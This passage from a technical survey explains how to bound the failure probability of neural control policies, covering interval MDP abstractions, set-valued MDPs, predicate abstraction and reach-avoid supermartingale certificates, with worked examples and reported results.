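Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, using networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each command had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice. The longest horizon they reached was seven decisions, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's MDP had up to 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of further splitting. The output mapped upper bounds on the failure probability across the start region. The bound was zero in part of the region, and the extra splitting revealed more such areas.

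These experiments did not involve rare failures. The fault probability was 0.2, so even the least likely pattern of faults over seven decisions had a probability of $0.2^7$, or about one in 78,000. The true failure probability from any single start state was therefore either zero or at least that high.

### Why a stochastic policy needs intervals

MOSAIC can stop splitting a group of states once every state in it leads to the same action. A softmax policy gives it no such stopping point, because the action probabilities usually change slightly with every small change in the state. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities, which turns the MDP into an interval MDP. These ranges narrow only when the groups get smaller, unlike intervals learned from data, which narrow with more observations.

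The construction combines two approximations. The environment abstraction $\hat E(\hat s,a)$ is a set that contains the next state for every concrete state in $\hat s$ when the agent takes action $a$. The policy abstraction consists of a lower limit $\hat\pi_L$ and an upper limit $\hat\pi_U$ on each action's probability:

$$\hat\pi_L(\hat s,a)\le\pi(a|s)\le\hat\pi_U(\hat s,a)\quad\text{for every } s\in\hat s$$

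As in MOSAIC, the method divides each abstract state into parts $\hat s_j$. The upper limit on the probability of moving from part $j$ to $\hat s'$ is then

$$\hat P_U(\hat s,j,\hat s')=\sum_{a:\,\hat E(\hat s_j,a)=\hat s'}\hat\pi_U(\hat s_j,a)$$

and the lower limit is the same sum with $\hat\pi_L$. The sum has more than one term when several actions lead to the same abstract state.

The failure bound comes from letting nature, the imagined opponent, pick the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The recursion gains a second maximum:

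$$u_k(\hat s)=\max_j\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{\hat s'}p(\hat s')\,u_{k-1}(\hat s')$$

Here $p$ can be any set of probabilities that lie within the intervals for part $j$ and add up to 1. This calculation is called robust value iteration. The worst $p$ is easy to find. We first give every next state its lower limit, then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and moving to the next most dangerous whenever a state reaches its upper limit.

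### A two-step example

Consider a car that is *far* from the vehicle ahead or *near* it. Each of these is an abstract state with a single part. When the car is far, braking keeps it far and accelerating brings it near. When it is near, braking takes it back to *far*, coasting keeps it near and accelerating causes a collision. Suppose the policy's probabilities vary within the groups as follows:

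| From | To *far* | To *near* | To *collision* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *far* | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0 |
| *near* | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A car that is *far* cannot collide within one decision, so $u_1(\text{far})=0$. For a car that is *near*, the worst-case collision probability is the upper limit, so $u_1(\text{near})=0.01$.

For two decisions from *near*, nature starts with the lower limits of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.001. These add up to 0.921, which leaves 0.079 to distribute. Collision is the worst outcome and can take another 0.009. *Near* is the next worst and can take 0.06. The last 0.01 goes to *far*. The resulting probabilities are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, so

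$$u_2(\text{near})=0.91\times0+0.08\times0.01+0.01\times1=0.0108$$

From *far*, nature moves the car to *near* as often as it can, which gives $u_2(\text{far})=0.04\times0.01=0.0004$.

Repeating the calculation with the most favorable transition probabilities gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much precision is lost by grouping states. The lowest collision probability is 0.001. Since at most 0.97 can go to *far*, at least 0.029 has to stay in *near*, and the total is $0.001+0.029\times0.001\approx0.00103$. The car's true failure probability over two decisions depends on where in the group it starts, and the interval MDP can only place it between 0.00103 and 0.0108.

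### Why the bound is sound

Bacci and Parker prove that the maximum failure probability of the interval MDP is never below the true failure probability of any concrete state in the group. The argument goes by induction on the number of decisions. Take a concrete state $s$ in part $j$ of $\hat s$. Its true action probabilities lie within the part's intervals and add up to 1, so nature is free to choose exactly those. Each action then leads to a concrete state inside the corresponding abstract state, whose bound for the remaining $k-1$ decisions is high enough by assumption. Nature picks the worst option, so the result is at least as high as the true value $q_k(s)$. It follows that

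$$\sup_{s\in S_0}q_k(s)\le\max_{\hat s\in\hat S_0}u_k(\hat s)$$

where $S_0$ is the set of start states and $\hat S_0$ the abstract states that cover it. (The paper prints "inf" instead of "sup" for the worst start, apparently by mistake.) The published proof takes a slightly different route and lets nature choose the upper limit of every interval at once. In the example above, the upper limits from *near* add up to 1.06, so they are not a valid set of probabilities. The theorem holds anyway, by the argument just given.

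The bound can still be far too high, because the analysis assumes the worst case separately at each decision. It can place the car at the most dangerous point of one group of states and then at the most dangerous point of the next, even if no real trajectory passes through both. These errors multiply, so if a crash takes three bad draws in a row and the analysis overstates the probability of each by a factor of 10, the bound is 1,000 times too high.

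### The shape of the groups

Boxes are simple to store but often enclose states that the system cannot reach. For example, a bouncing ball might be fast near the ground and slow high up. A box around all these states also includes states where the ball is slow and near the ground, which means it is about to stop bouncing. If stopping counts as failure, the box makes failure look possible when it is not.

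Bacci and Parker therefore use template polyhedra, which can have slanted sides. The analyst fixes a list of directions $\delta$ in advance. For each direction, the polyhedron around a set $X$ extends just far enough to enclose the set:

$$\{\,s:\ \delta\cdot s\le\max_{x\in X}\,\delta\cdot x\ \text{ for every direction }\delta\,\}$$

If the directions are the coordinate axes, the polyhedra are boxes. Adding the diagonals gives octagons, which also limit the sum and the difference of two variables, such as height and speed. The analyst can also choose other directions, for example to match the boundaries where the policy's preferred action changes.

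### Bounding the network exactly

To find the limits on the action probabilities within a polyhedron, the method computes the highest and lowest value of each logit. It does this with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only nonlinear parts of the network before softmax are the ReLUs, and one extra variable $b$, equal to 0 or 1, is enough to describe each of them. If $h$ is the ReLU's input, $z$ its output and $M$ a number larger than any value that occurs, the constraints are

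$$0\le z-h\le Mb,\qquad 0\le z\le M(1-b)$$

When $b=0$, the constraints on the left force $z=h$ and those on the right require this value to be non-negative, so the ReLU outputs its input unchanged. When $b=1$, the output must be zero and the input cannot be positive. An input of 3 therefore requires $b=0$ and gives an output of 3, while an input of −2 requires $b=1$ and gives an output of 0.

A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons needs 128 such variables. In the worst case a solver has to check every combination, but in practice it can rule out most combinations early. The polyhedron adds one linear constraint per direction. For a policy with two actions, the method solves four programs per polyhedron to find the maximum and minimum of each logit.

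The softmax bounds used for single decisions then turn the logit limits into probability limits. (The paper's formula for the upper limit has one minus the lowest logit where it needs the lowest logit, which looks like another misprint.) Each logit limit is exact, but combining them can loosen the probability limits. The same kind of program could avoid this by maximizing the difference between two logits directly. For a policy with two actions, that would make the probability limits exact too.

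### Deciding where to split

Large groups give wide intervals, so the method keeps splitting a polyhedron until no action's probability varies by more than a threshold $\phi$ within it. To save time, it first runs the network on 1,000 random states from the polyhedron. If any action's sampled probabilities vary by more than $\phi$, it splits the polyhedron without solving any mixed-integer programs. Sampling can only underestimate the variation, so the method confirms the range with the mixed-integer program before accepting a polyhedron.

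The samples also determine where to cut. For each template direction, the method sorts the $m$ sampled states along that direction and looks for a point where high probabilities of an action give way to low ones. It scores a cut after the $k$-th state by the cross-entropy

$$H=-\frac1m\left[\sum_{i\le k}\ln p_i+\sum_{i>k}\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the action's probability in the $i$-th state. Low scores are better. For sorted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, a cut after the third state scores 0.15 and a cut after the second scores 0.59. The method cuts along the direction with the lowest score, subject to a minimum size that prevents very thin slices.

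Both rules suit policies that switch clearly between actions, but they work poorly for rare unsafe actions. Bacci and Parker used values of $\phi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the method can accept a polyhedron in which the probability of an unsafe action ranges from one in a million to 9%. The cross-entropy score also cannot separate states where the probability is one in a thousand from states where it is one in a million. If an action's probability is below 0.5 in every sampled state, each state fits better on the "low" side, so the best cut is at the edge. Bacci and Parker give some samples more weight to correct for skewed probabilities, but no choice of weights changes which side a state fits better.

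Splitting the polyhedra according to the logits would make more sense for rare actions. If the gap between two logits varies by at most 0.7 within a polyhedron, the upper bound on the rarer action's probability is at most about twice the lower bound, however small both are.

### Results on three control tasks

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small tasks. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car that can only speed up or slow down at 1 metre per second squared follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second. In the third, the policy balances a pendulum by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the ball task and 64 for the other two.

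An optional shortcut reuses an existing abstract state whenever a new one lies entirely inside it. This keeps the model small but can loosen the bound, because the analysis then treats the system as if it could be anywhere in the larger state. The table shows selected results for the larger of the two start regions tested for the ball.

| Task and horizon | Shape | $\phi$ | Reuse | Upper bound | Minutes |
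|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Bouncing ball, 20 decisions | Box | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | Octagon | 0.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| | Box | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Cruise control, 7 decisions | Box | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| | Octagon | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| | Octagon | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| | Octagon | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| | Custom directions | 0.33 | No | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum, 6 decisions | Box | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

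Octagons gave lower bounds than boxes in every cruise-control setting. Custom directions, chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries, did not improve on octagons. With reuse on and a $\phi$ of 0.33, custom directions gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the custom directions produced large groups that eventually overlapped with the failure states.

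Most of the horizons are the longest that the method could handle within three hours, nearly all of which went into building the interval MDP. The best cruise-control run produced 7,609 polyhedra and an interval MDP with 16,899 states, although the policy made only seven decisions. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem in a related method for networks in a control loop. That method also depends on repeated splitting, and its bounds become looser as the horizon grows.

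The number of state variables matters even more than the horizon. Dividing each variable's range into 100 pieces gives 10,000 groups for two variables and 100 million for four.

### What a loose bound means

A high upper bound on the failure probability is not evidence that a policy is dangerous. In the bouncing ball example, the same policy, start region and horizon gave upper bounds of 0.63 and 0.0. Both are correct, and the 0.0 bound shows that the policy is safe over 20 decisions. The 0.63 came entirely from boxes that included states the ball never reaches.

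If the bound of 0.0 is exact and not rounded, no sequence of 20 actions can make the ball stop, because the interval MDP of a softmax policy includes every sequence of actions. Even an untrained policy would then get the same bound.

The cruise-control bound of 0.031 applies to less than a second of driving. The start region includes a car 3 metres behind the other vehicle and driving at 32 metres per second, which is 4 metres per second faster than that vehicle. Even if this car brakes throughout, it closes the gap in about 0.84 seconds. If the seven decisions had lasted longer than that, the worst-case failure probability would have been 1 for every policy, and no sound method could have produced this bound.

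A bound of 0.031 is more than 300,000 times aviation's hourly limit of $10^{-7}$ for hazardous failures, and it covers a much shorter period. The policy's actual failure probability may be much lower, but the analysis cannot establish that. Proving a bound near aviation's limit would require far smaller groups and far longer horizons, both of which make the interval MDP larger.

### Training the policy on groups

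Much of this work is necessary because the network assigns slightly different action probabilities to nearby states. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the continuous state space into a finite number of "decision units" and train the policy on the units instead of on exact states, so all states in a unit have the same action probabilities. For example, a car with a gap of 10.3 metres and one with a gap of 11.8 metres might fall into the same unit.

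The verifier needs to run the network only once to get the probabilities for a whole unit. It needs no mixed-integer programs, and the size and structure of the network hardly matter. Since the probabilities within a unit are exact, an ordinary MDP is enough, as it was for MOSAIC. The remaining uncertainty comes from the system's movement, because the states in one unit can lead to several other units. Yang and colleagues also reuse abstract states based on the units, which slows the growth of the model. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method, with less computation.

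This approach cannot verify an existing policy trained in the usual way. One could round its inputs to the centre of each unit, but that creates a different policy, which may perform worse. The deployed software must also use exactly the same division into units as the verifier, including at the borders.

Coarse units reduce the computation needed for verification but prevent the policy from reacting to small differences. The loss in performance may be small. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), controllers trained on abstract states performed about as well as normally trained ones on four classic control problems. The paper proposes using counterexamples from verification to guide training. Jin, Tian and colleagues later combined training and verification in one framework in *Trainify*.

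### Keeping probabilities tied to their causes

When the groups form a fixed grid, a single action can lead to several of them, which makes ordinary intervals loose. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. Accelerating leads to one of two dangerous regions, depending on where in its group the car started. An interval MDP gives each of these regions a range from 0 to 0.1. These ranges allow the car to reach both regions with probability 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2, although it accelerates only 10% of the time. A finer grid that divides the same area into five regions makes the bound worse, raising the total to 0.5.

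Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this with set-valued MDPs. These keep the probability of each cause fixed and let nature choose only where in the resulting set of regions the system lands. Their method applies this to random disturbances, but it also fits a policy trained on decision units, whose action probabilities are exact. If $N(\hat s,a)$ is the set of units that action $a$ can lead to from $\hat s$, then

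$$u_k(\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\max_{\hat s'\in N(\hat s,a)}u_{k-1}(\hat s')$$

In the example, the dangerous regions now have a total probability of 0.1 however finely the grid divides them.

In one experiment, a fixed controller regulated the temperature of four rooms, with the states divided into 20,737 regions. The interval MDP gave an average lower bound of 0.857 on the probability of success, and the set-valued MDP raised this to 0.975. Building and solving the set-valued model took about seven minutes, compared with two for the interval MDP. In simulations from 100 random starting regions, with 1,000 runs each, the success rate was 1.000 to three decimal places. The interval MDP's bound therefore allowed an average failure probability of about 14%, although failures were extremely rare or absent.

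A follow-up, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026), shows that under mild conditions on the system, the bounds from set-valued MDPs approach the true probability as the grid becomes finer. Interval MDPs built in the usual way, from the sets of states reachable in one step, have no such guarantee. The result does not apply directly to Bacci and Parker's method, which encloses the outcome of each action in a single polyhedron instead of spreading it over a grid. Their intervals shrink towards the true probabilities as the polyhedra shrink, but the number of polyhedra soon becomes unmanageable.

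### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound of 1 can mean that the policy almost always fails or that the analysis was too coarse. A lower bound can distinguish these cases, but it must be calculated separately, using the probabilities that make failure least likely and counting an abstract state as a failure only if every state in it is one.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute upper and lower bounds without a time limit. Their policies are deterministic and their state variables are integers, so all the randomness comes from the environment. They group states by which linear conditions, such as $x+y\le1$, each state satisfies, rather than by cells of a grid. The list of conditions starts with a single one that separates unsafe states from the rest.

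If the failure bound is above the limit, the algorithm collects the most probable paths to failure and checks whether a single start state can produce all of them, with the policy choosing the required actions along the way. If the check succeeds, the paths' total probability is a lower bound on the true failure probability. If it fails, the algorithm adds a condition that separates the states it had wrongly grouped together, and repeats the calculation. It therefore splits groups only where they have caused a false alarm.

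The tests used planning problems and networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The algorithm finished 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For one of the larger networks, it bounded the failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19 in about two hours. General-purpose model checkers solved only one case when given the same networks as part of the model.

Several cases ended with an upper bound of 1. For a policy that stacks six blocks, the lower bound was 0.95, so the policy fails nearly every time. For a policy that drives a delivery truck, the lower bound was 0.1, so its true failure probability could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

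## Proving a bound that holds for unlimited time

Dividing the states into groups works only for short horizons, because the analysis has to follow the system through every group it might enter. A supermartingale certificate avoids this by assigning a number to every state. If that number falls on average at each decision, we can bound the failure probability over any number of decisions with a short argument.

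### The conditions on a certificate

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that a system reaches a target, such as a charging dock, without first entering a failure state, with probability at least $r$. Let $x$ be the current state and $x'$ the next one. A continuous function $V$ is a reach-avoid supermartingale if, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$,

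$$\begin{aligned}
V(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{in every state}\\
V(x)&\le 1 &&\text{in every permitted start state}\\
V(x)&\ge \tfrac{1}{1-r} &&\text{in every failure state}\\
\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x]&\le V(x)-\varepsilon &&\text{outside the target, wherever } V(x)\le\tfrac{1}{1-r}
\end{aligned}$$

For $r=0.99$, the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every failure state. The system can fail only if this value rises at least a hundredfold, but the value tends to decrease at every decision.

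### Why failure is unlikely

For a single run, $X_t$ is the value of $V$ at decision $t$, with two exceptions. Once the system reaches the target, $X_t$ stays at 0. Once $V$ reaches $1/(1-r)$, $X_t$ stays at $1/(1-r)$. Until either happens, $X_t$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each decision. Its expected value therefore never rises above its starting value, which is at most 1.

Every run that has reached the upper level by decision $n$ contributes $1/(1-r)$ to the average of $X_n$, and no run contributes less than zero. Therefore

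$$1\ge\mathbb{E}[X_n]\ge\frac{1}{1-r}\,\Pr(\text{upper level reached by decision } n)$$

and the probability on the right is at most $1-r$. This limit is the same for every $n$, so it also holds for unlimited time. The system cannot fail before reaching the target without reaching the upper level, so its failure probability is at most $1-r$ too.

The constant $\varepsilon$ rules out runs that avoid failure by continuing forever without reaching the target. Each decision made before a run reaches the target or the upper level lowers the expected value by at least $\varepsilon$. The expected value can fall by at most 1 in total, so a run makes at most $1/\varepsilon$ such decisions on average, and with probability 1 it eventually reaches either the target or the upper level.

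The same argument works from any other state, so a certificate gives an upper bound of $(1-r)V(x)$ on the failure probability from every state $x$. The guarantee holds only until the system reaches the target. If a robot reaches its dock and then drives off again, the guarantee does not cover any failure after it docks.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot starts at most 3 metres from its dock, and a staircase begins 8 metres from the dock. At each decision, the policy moves the robot 1 metre towards the dock with probability 0.9 and 1 metre towards the stairs with probability 0.1. If $x$ is the distance from the dock, we can try the certificate $V(x)=8^{x-3}$. Its expected value after one decision is

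$$0.9\cdot8^{x-4}+0.1\cdot8^{x-2}=(0.1125+0.8)\,V(x)=0.9125\,V(x)$$

One line of algebra shows that the value decreases by 8.75% on average at each of the infinitely many positions outside the dock. The value is at most 1 at the start and at least $8^5=32{,}768$ at the stairs, so the robot falls down the stairs with probability at most one in 32,768, or about $3.1\times10^{-5}$, however many decisions it makes. From exactly 3 metres away, the true probability is about $1.7\times10^{-5}$.

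The bound depends heavily on the certificate's shape. The straight line $V(x)=(x+1)/4$ also satisfies the conditions, but it reaches only 2.25 at the stairs, which gives a bound of 44% on the failure probability. As with interval abstractions, a high bound may result from a loose proof rather than a dangerous policy.

The slack in the inequality also protects against errors in the model. The exponential certificate keeps falling as long as the probability of moving towards the stairs is below 1/9, so the bound of $3.1\times10^{-5}$ would still hold if that probability were 0.11 instead of 0.1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) makes this kind of reasoning systematic by adding the unknown parameter to the state as a variable that never changes. One certificate can then take a different shape for each value of the parameter and still cover all of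 them.

### Tasks that never end

A controller that keeps a car in its lane has no target to reach, so one can leave the target empty and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The certificate then only has to avoid rising, which makes it a stochastic barrier function, an older kind of certificate. A positive $\varepsilon$ would be impossible here because it would force every run to end at the upper level.

Even the weaker condition is out of reach for the many softmax policies that eventually fail with probability 1. They need a fixed horizon. Suppose the certificate may rise by up to $\beta$ on average at each decision. After $H$ decisions, the expected value of $X_H$ is at most $1+\beta H$, so the failure probability within that time is at most

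$$(1-r)(1+\beta H)$$

With $r=0.999999$, $\beta=0.001$ and 36,000 decisions (one hour at 10 per second), the bound is $3.7\times10^{-5}$. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a relaxation of this kind for finite horizons and lets the certificate change over time. Its guarantees extend to an infinite horizon only if the relaxation eventually becomes zero.

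### Learning and checking a certificate

People can rarely guess a certificate for a real system. Žikelić and colleagues represent $V$ as a neural network and search for it with two programs, a learner and a verifier, that run in a loop. The learner trains the network on sample states and penalises it wherever it breaks a condition. The verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold in every state. If it fails, it returns the offending states to the learner as counterexamples.

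The verifier can examine only finitely many states, so it places a grid over the state space and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $Ld$. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the system's dynamics. Suppose the distance from a state to its nearest grid point is at most $\tau$. Then:

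- $V$ itself differs between the two points by at most $L_V\tau$.
- The policy's action differs by at most $L_\pi\tau$.
- The next state differs by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, because both the state and the action have changed.
- $V$ at the next state differs by at most $L_VL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$.

Adding the differences in $V$ gives the margin the verifier needs. If every relevant grid point $\tilde x$ satisfies

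$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid \tilde x]<V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big)$$

then the expected value falls in all the states between the grid points as well. With $L_V=10$, $L_f=1.2$ and $L_\pi=2$, $K$ is 46, so a grid with $\tau=0.001$ requires a fall of at least 0.046 per decision.

The expected value has no simple formula because $V$ is a neural network. The verifier divides the range of the environment's noise into cells, uses interval propagation to bound $V$ from above in each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The learner can use an average over a few random samples, since an error there can produce a worse candidate but not a false proof.

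Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with about two state variables each: a linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance problem. They proved success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. With a simpler variant that first learned to reach the target and added safety only afterwards, they proved 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and could not prove a probability for the third.

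In these runs, the learner adjusted the policy along with the certificate. When the group kept poorly trained policies fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the policies, it proved bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Anyone verifying an existing policy therefore has to check that the loop certified that policy and not a modified version. A search that ends without a certificate is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe, the grid may be too coarse, or the learner may have missed a certificate by chance.

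### Why rare failures are hard to certify

The proofs above allow failure probabilities of 3% or more. Much smaller limits are difficult because the certificate has to climb from 1 to $1/(1-r)$ between the start states and the failure states. For $r=0.999999$, it climbs to 1,000,000. If the shortest distance between the two sets is $D$, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

$$L_V\ge\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{1-r}-1\right)$$

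Suppose the state is a position and $D$ is 1 metre, so that $L_V$ is at least 999,999. In a start state, $V$ is at most 1 and its expected value at the next state cannot be negative, so the margin $\tau K$ must be less than 1. Since $K$ is at least $L_V$, the grid spacing $\tau$ can be at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. A uniform grid over one square metre would need at least about a trillion points.

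### Taking the logarithm

The corridor certificate suggests a remedy. At the stairs, $8^{x-3}$ rises at a rate of about 68,000 per metre, but its natural logarithm is a straight line that rises by only 2.08 per metre. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train a network $W$ to represent $\ln V$. Its conditions are the logarithms of the original ones. $W$ is at most 0 at the start and at least $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ in failure states, and where the original certificate has to fall,

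$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{W(x')}\mid x\big]\le W(x)-\varepsilon$$

For $r=0.999999$, the required climb shrinks from 999,999 to about 13.8. Nothing is lost in the proof, because $e^W$ is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale.

The gain comes from treating the error between grid points as a multiplicative factor. If $W$ at the next state can differ by up to $\tau K$, $e^W$ can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\tau K}$, which is close to 1 for a fine grid. The ordinary check subtracts a fixed amount based on the steepest part of the certificate, even where the certificate is nearly flat.

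Suppose $r=0.9999$, $W=5$ at the point being checked, the logarithmic version has a Lipschitz constant of 20, and the grid spacing is 0.001. The ordinary check would require the next expected value of $V$ to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a non-negative function. The logarithmic check requires it to be below 145.5, slightly less than the current value of 148.4. The ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to match that threshold.

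Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. In their example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the first layer amplifies by up to 5 and the second by up to 2, which gives 10. But most of the first layer's effect goes to a neuron whose output has a weight of only 1. Accounting for this lowers the constant to 6. A further refinement treats a ReLU as the average of the identity function and the absolute value, which lowers the constant to 4, its true value for this network.

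### Results up to 99.9999%

Badings and colleagues compared four versions of the loop on four tasks with two state variables. They ran each version ten times per setting with a 30-minute limit, and counted a setting as solved if at least eight runs finished. The table shows the average time and the highest success probability that each version proved, out of seven levels from 80% to 99.9999%.

| Task | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Tighter constants only | Neither |
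|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear system | 99.9999% (42 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9% (699 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 99.9999% (175 s) | 99% (668 s) | none | none |
| Pendulum | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 90% (191 s) | 80% (721 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99% (391 s) | 80% (252 s) |

At the highest level, the full method finished 39 of its 40 runs. With three state variables, it proved a bound of 99.9999% for one system in under eight minutes. For another, a planar robot, it proved 99.99% but failed at 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved bounds of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

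These bounds are far stronger than those interval abstractions have produced, and they have no time limit. But the tasks may be easier than the percentages make them seem. In the linear system as Žikelić and colleagues define it, noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per decision, while the failure regions begin 1.4 from the centre. A controller that steadily pulls the system inward may never fail, which would explain why proving a 99.9999% bound took no longer than proving an 80% bound.

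Both groups also assume a deterministic policy and place all the randomness in the environment. They pretrained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally trains a stochastic policy, but the 99.9999% figure does not apply to a version of the policy that samples its actions.

### Policies that draw their actions at random

Mallik and Žikelić also exclude policies that randomise between actions. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give the definition needed for such policies in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, where the expected value of the certificate includes the policy's random choice. Their certificates prove that a property holds with probability 1, so they cannot directly bound a small but nonzero failure probability. Abate and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can supply certificates. With a suitable reward, a constant minus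 the policy's value function (its expected discounted reward from each state) is a valid certificate. They confirmed this on a small grid world.

The rest of this derivation is our own and not a published result. For a policy with a finite list of actions, we average the certificate over the actions as well as the noise:

$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x,a]\le V(x)-\varepsilon$$

The same proof works whether the randomness comes from the policy or from a slippery floor, because it uses only the expected value of $V$ at the next state of the induced Markov chain. In the corridor example, the randomness came entirely from the policy.

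The inequality also limits how often the policy can sample an action that leads straight to a failure state. Such an action adds at least $\pi(a|x)/(1-r)$ to the sum, so its probability can be at most $(1-r)V(x)$. For $r=0.999999$, this limit is one in a million where $V=1$ and one in a thousand where $V=1{,}000$.

Checking this condition on a grid requires care, because the action probabilities also change between grid points. With an ordinary certificate, a small change can be ruinous. If the probability of a disastrous action rises by 0.0001, the expected value rises by up to 100 when $V$ reaches a million. The logarithmic certificate avoids this. Suppose every logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_z$. Within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, the numerator of the softmax formula grows by a factor of at most $e^{L_z\tau}$, and the denominator shrinks by no more than the same factor.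 Every action probability therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{2L_z\tau}$, however small it is. Let $L_W$ be the Lipschitz constant of $W$, and let $W_{\min}$ be a lower bound on $W$ within that distance. It is then enough to check that

$$\ln\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{W(x')}\mid\tilde x,a\big]<W_{\min}-\tau\,(L_WL_f+2L_z)$$

With $L_W=15$, $L_f=1$, $L_z=10$ and $\tau=0.001$, the margin is 0.035. The required success probability affects the margin indirectly, through how steep the functions must be. Suppose a policy has to switch between two actions over a distance $D$, and each action has a one-in-a-million probability on the side where it is wrong. The logit gap then has to change by twice 13.8, or 27.6, over that distance, so $L_z$ is at least $13.8/D$. $L_W$ is also at least $13.8/D$ when the start and failure states are a distance $D$ apart.

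Sampling makes the analysis easier in one respect, because softmax probabilities change smoothly with the state. A policy that always takes the most likely action from a finite list jumps from one action to another, which violates the assumption that the policy is Lipschitz continuous.

### Gaussian actions and bounded noise

The existing theory applies to a Gaussian policy, $a=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)z$, if we treat $z$ as part of the environment, alongside noise from the wind and the road. The policy is then deterministic, with the pair $(\mu(x),\sigma(x))$ as its action, and the expected value of the certificate includes the randomness from $z$.

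Badings and colleagues require the noise to stay within a bounded set, but $z$ can be arbitrarily large. The simplest solution is to change the software itself so that it redraws $z$ whenever its size exceeds a limit $c$. A difference of $\tau$ in the state then changes the action by at most $(L_\mu+cL_\sigma)\tau$, which replaces $L_\pi\tau$ in the calculation of $K$. If $\sigma$ is the same in every state, the $cL_\sigma$ term is zero.

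If the deployed policy has no such limit, a sound proof must account for the rare large draws. Counting each of them as a failure adds

$$\frac{2\,(1-\Phi(c))}{1-r}$$

to the expected value of $V$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $r=0.999999$, a cut-off of 3 standard deviations adds about 2,700, which makes a proof from a start state impossible. A cut-off of 6.1 adds about 0.001. States with a very small $V$ need an even higher cut-off, because $V$ has to fall there too.

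Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise if its components are independent. They transform each component into a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1, which the verifier can divide into finitely many cells. The outermost cells still contain arbitrarily large draws, so they must be small enough to keep their probability tiny. Draws that carry the system out of the bounded state space must also have tiny probability, because the analysis has to count them as failures unless something physically prevents the system from leaving.

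### Continuous time

The certificates discussed so far describe the system only at the moments when it makes a decision. A fast vehicle could pass through a thin barrier between two decisions without being in a failure state at either one. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends certificates to the time between decisions for systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously.

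For a single state variable with average velocity $f$ and noise strength $g$, the certificate's expected rate of change is

$$\mathcal{G}V(x)=f(x)\,V'(x)+\tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x)$$

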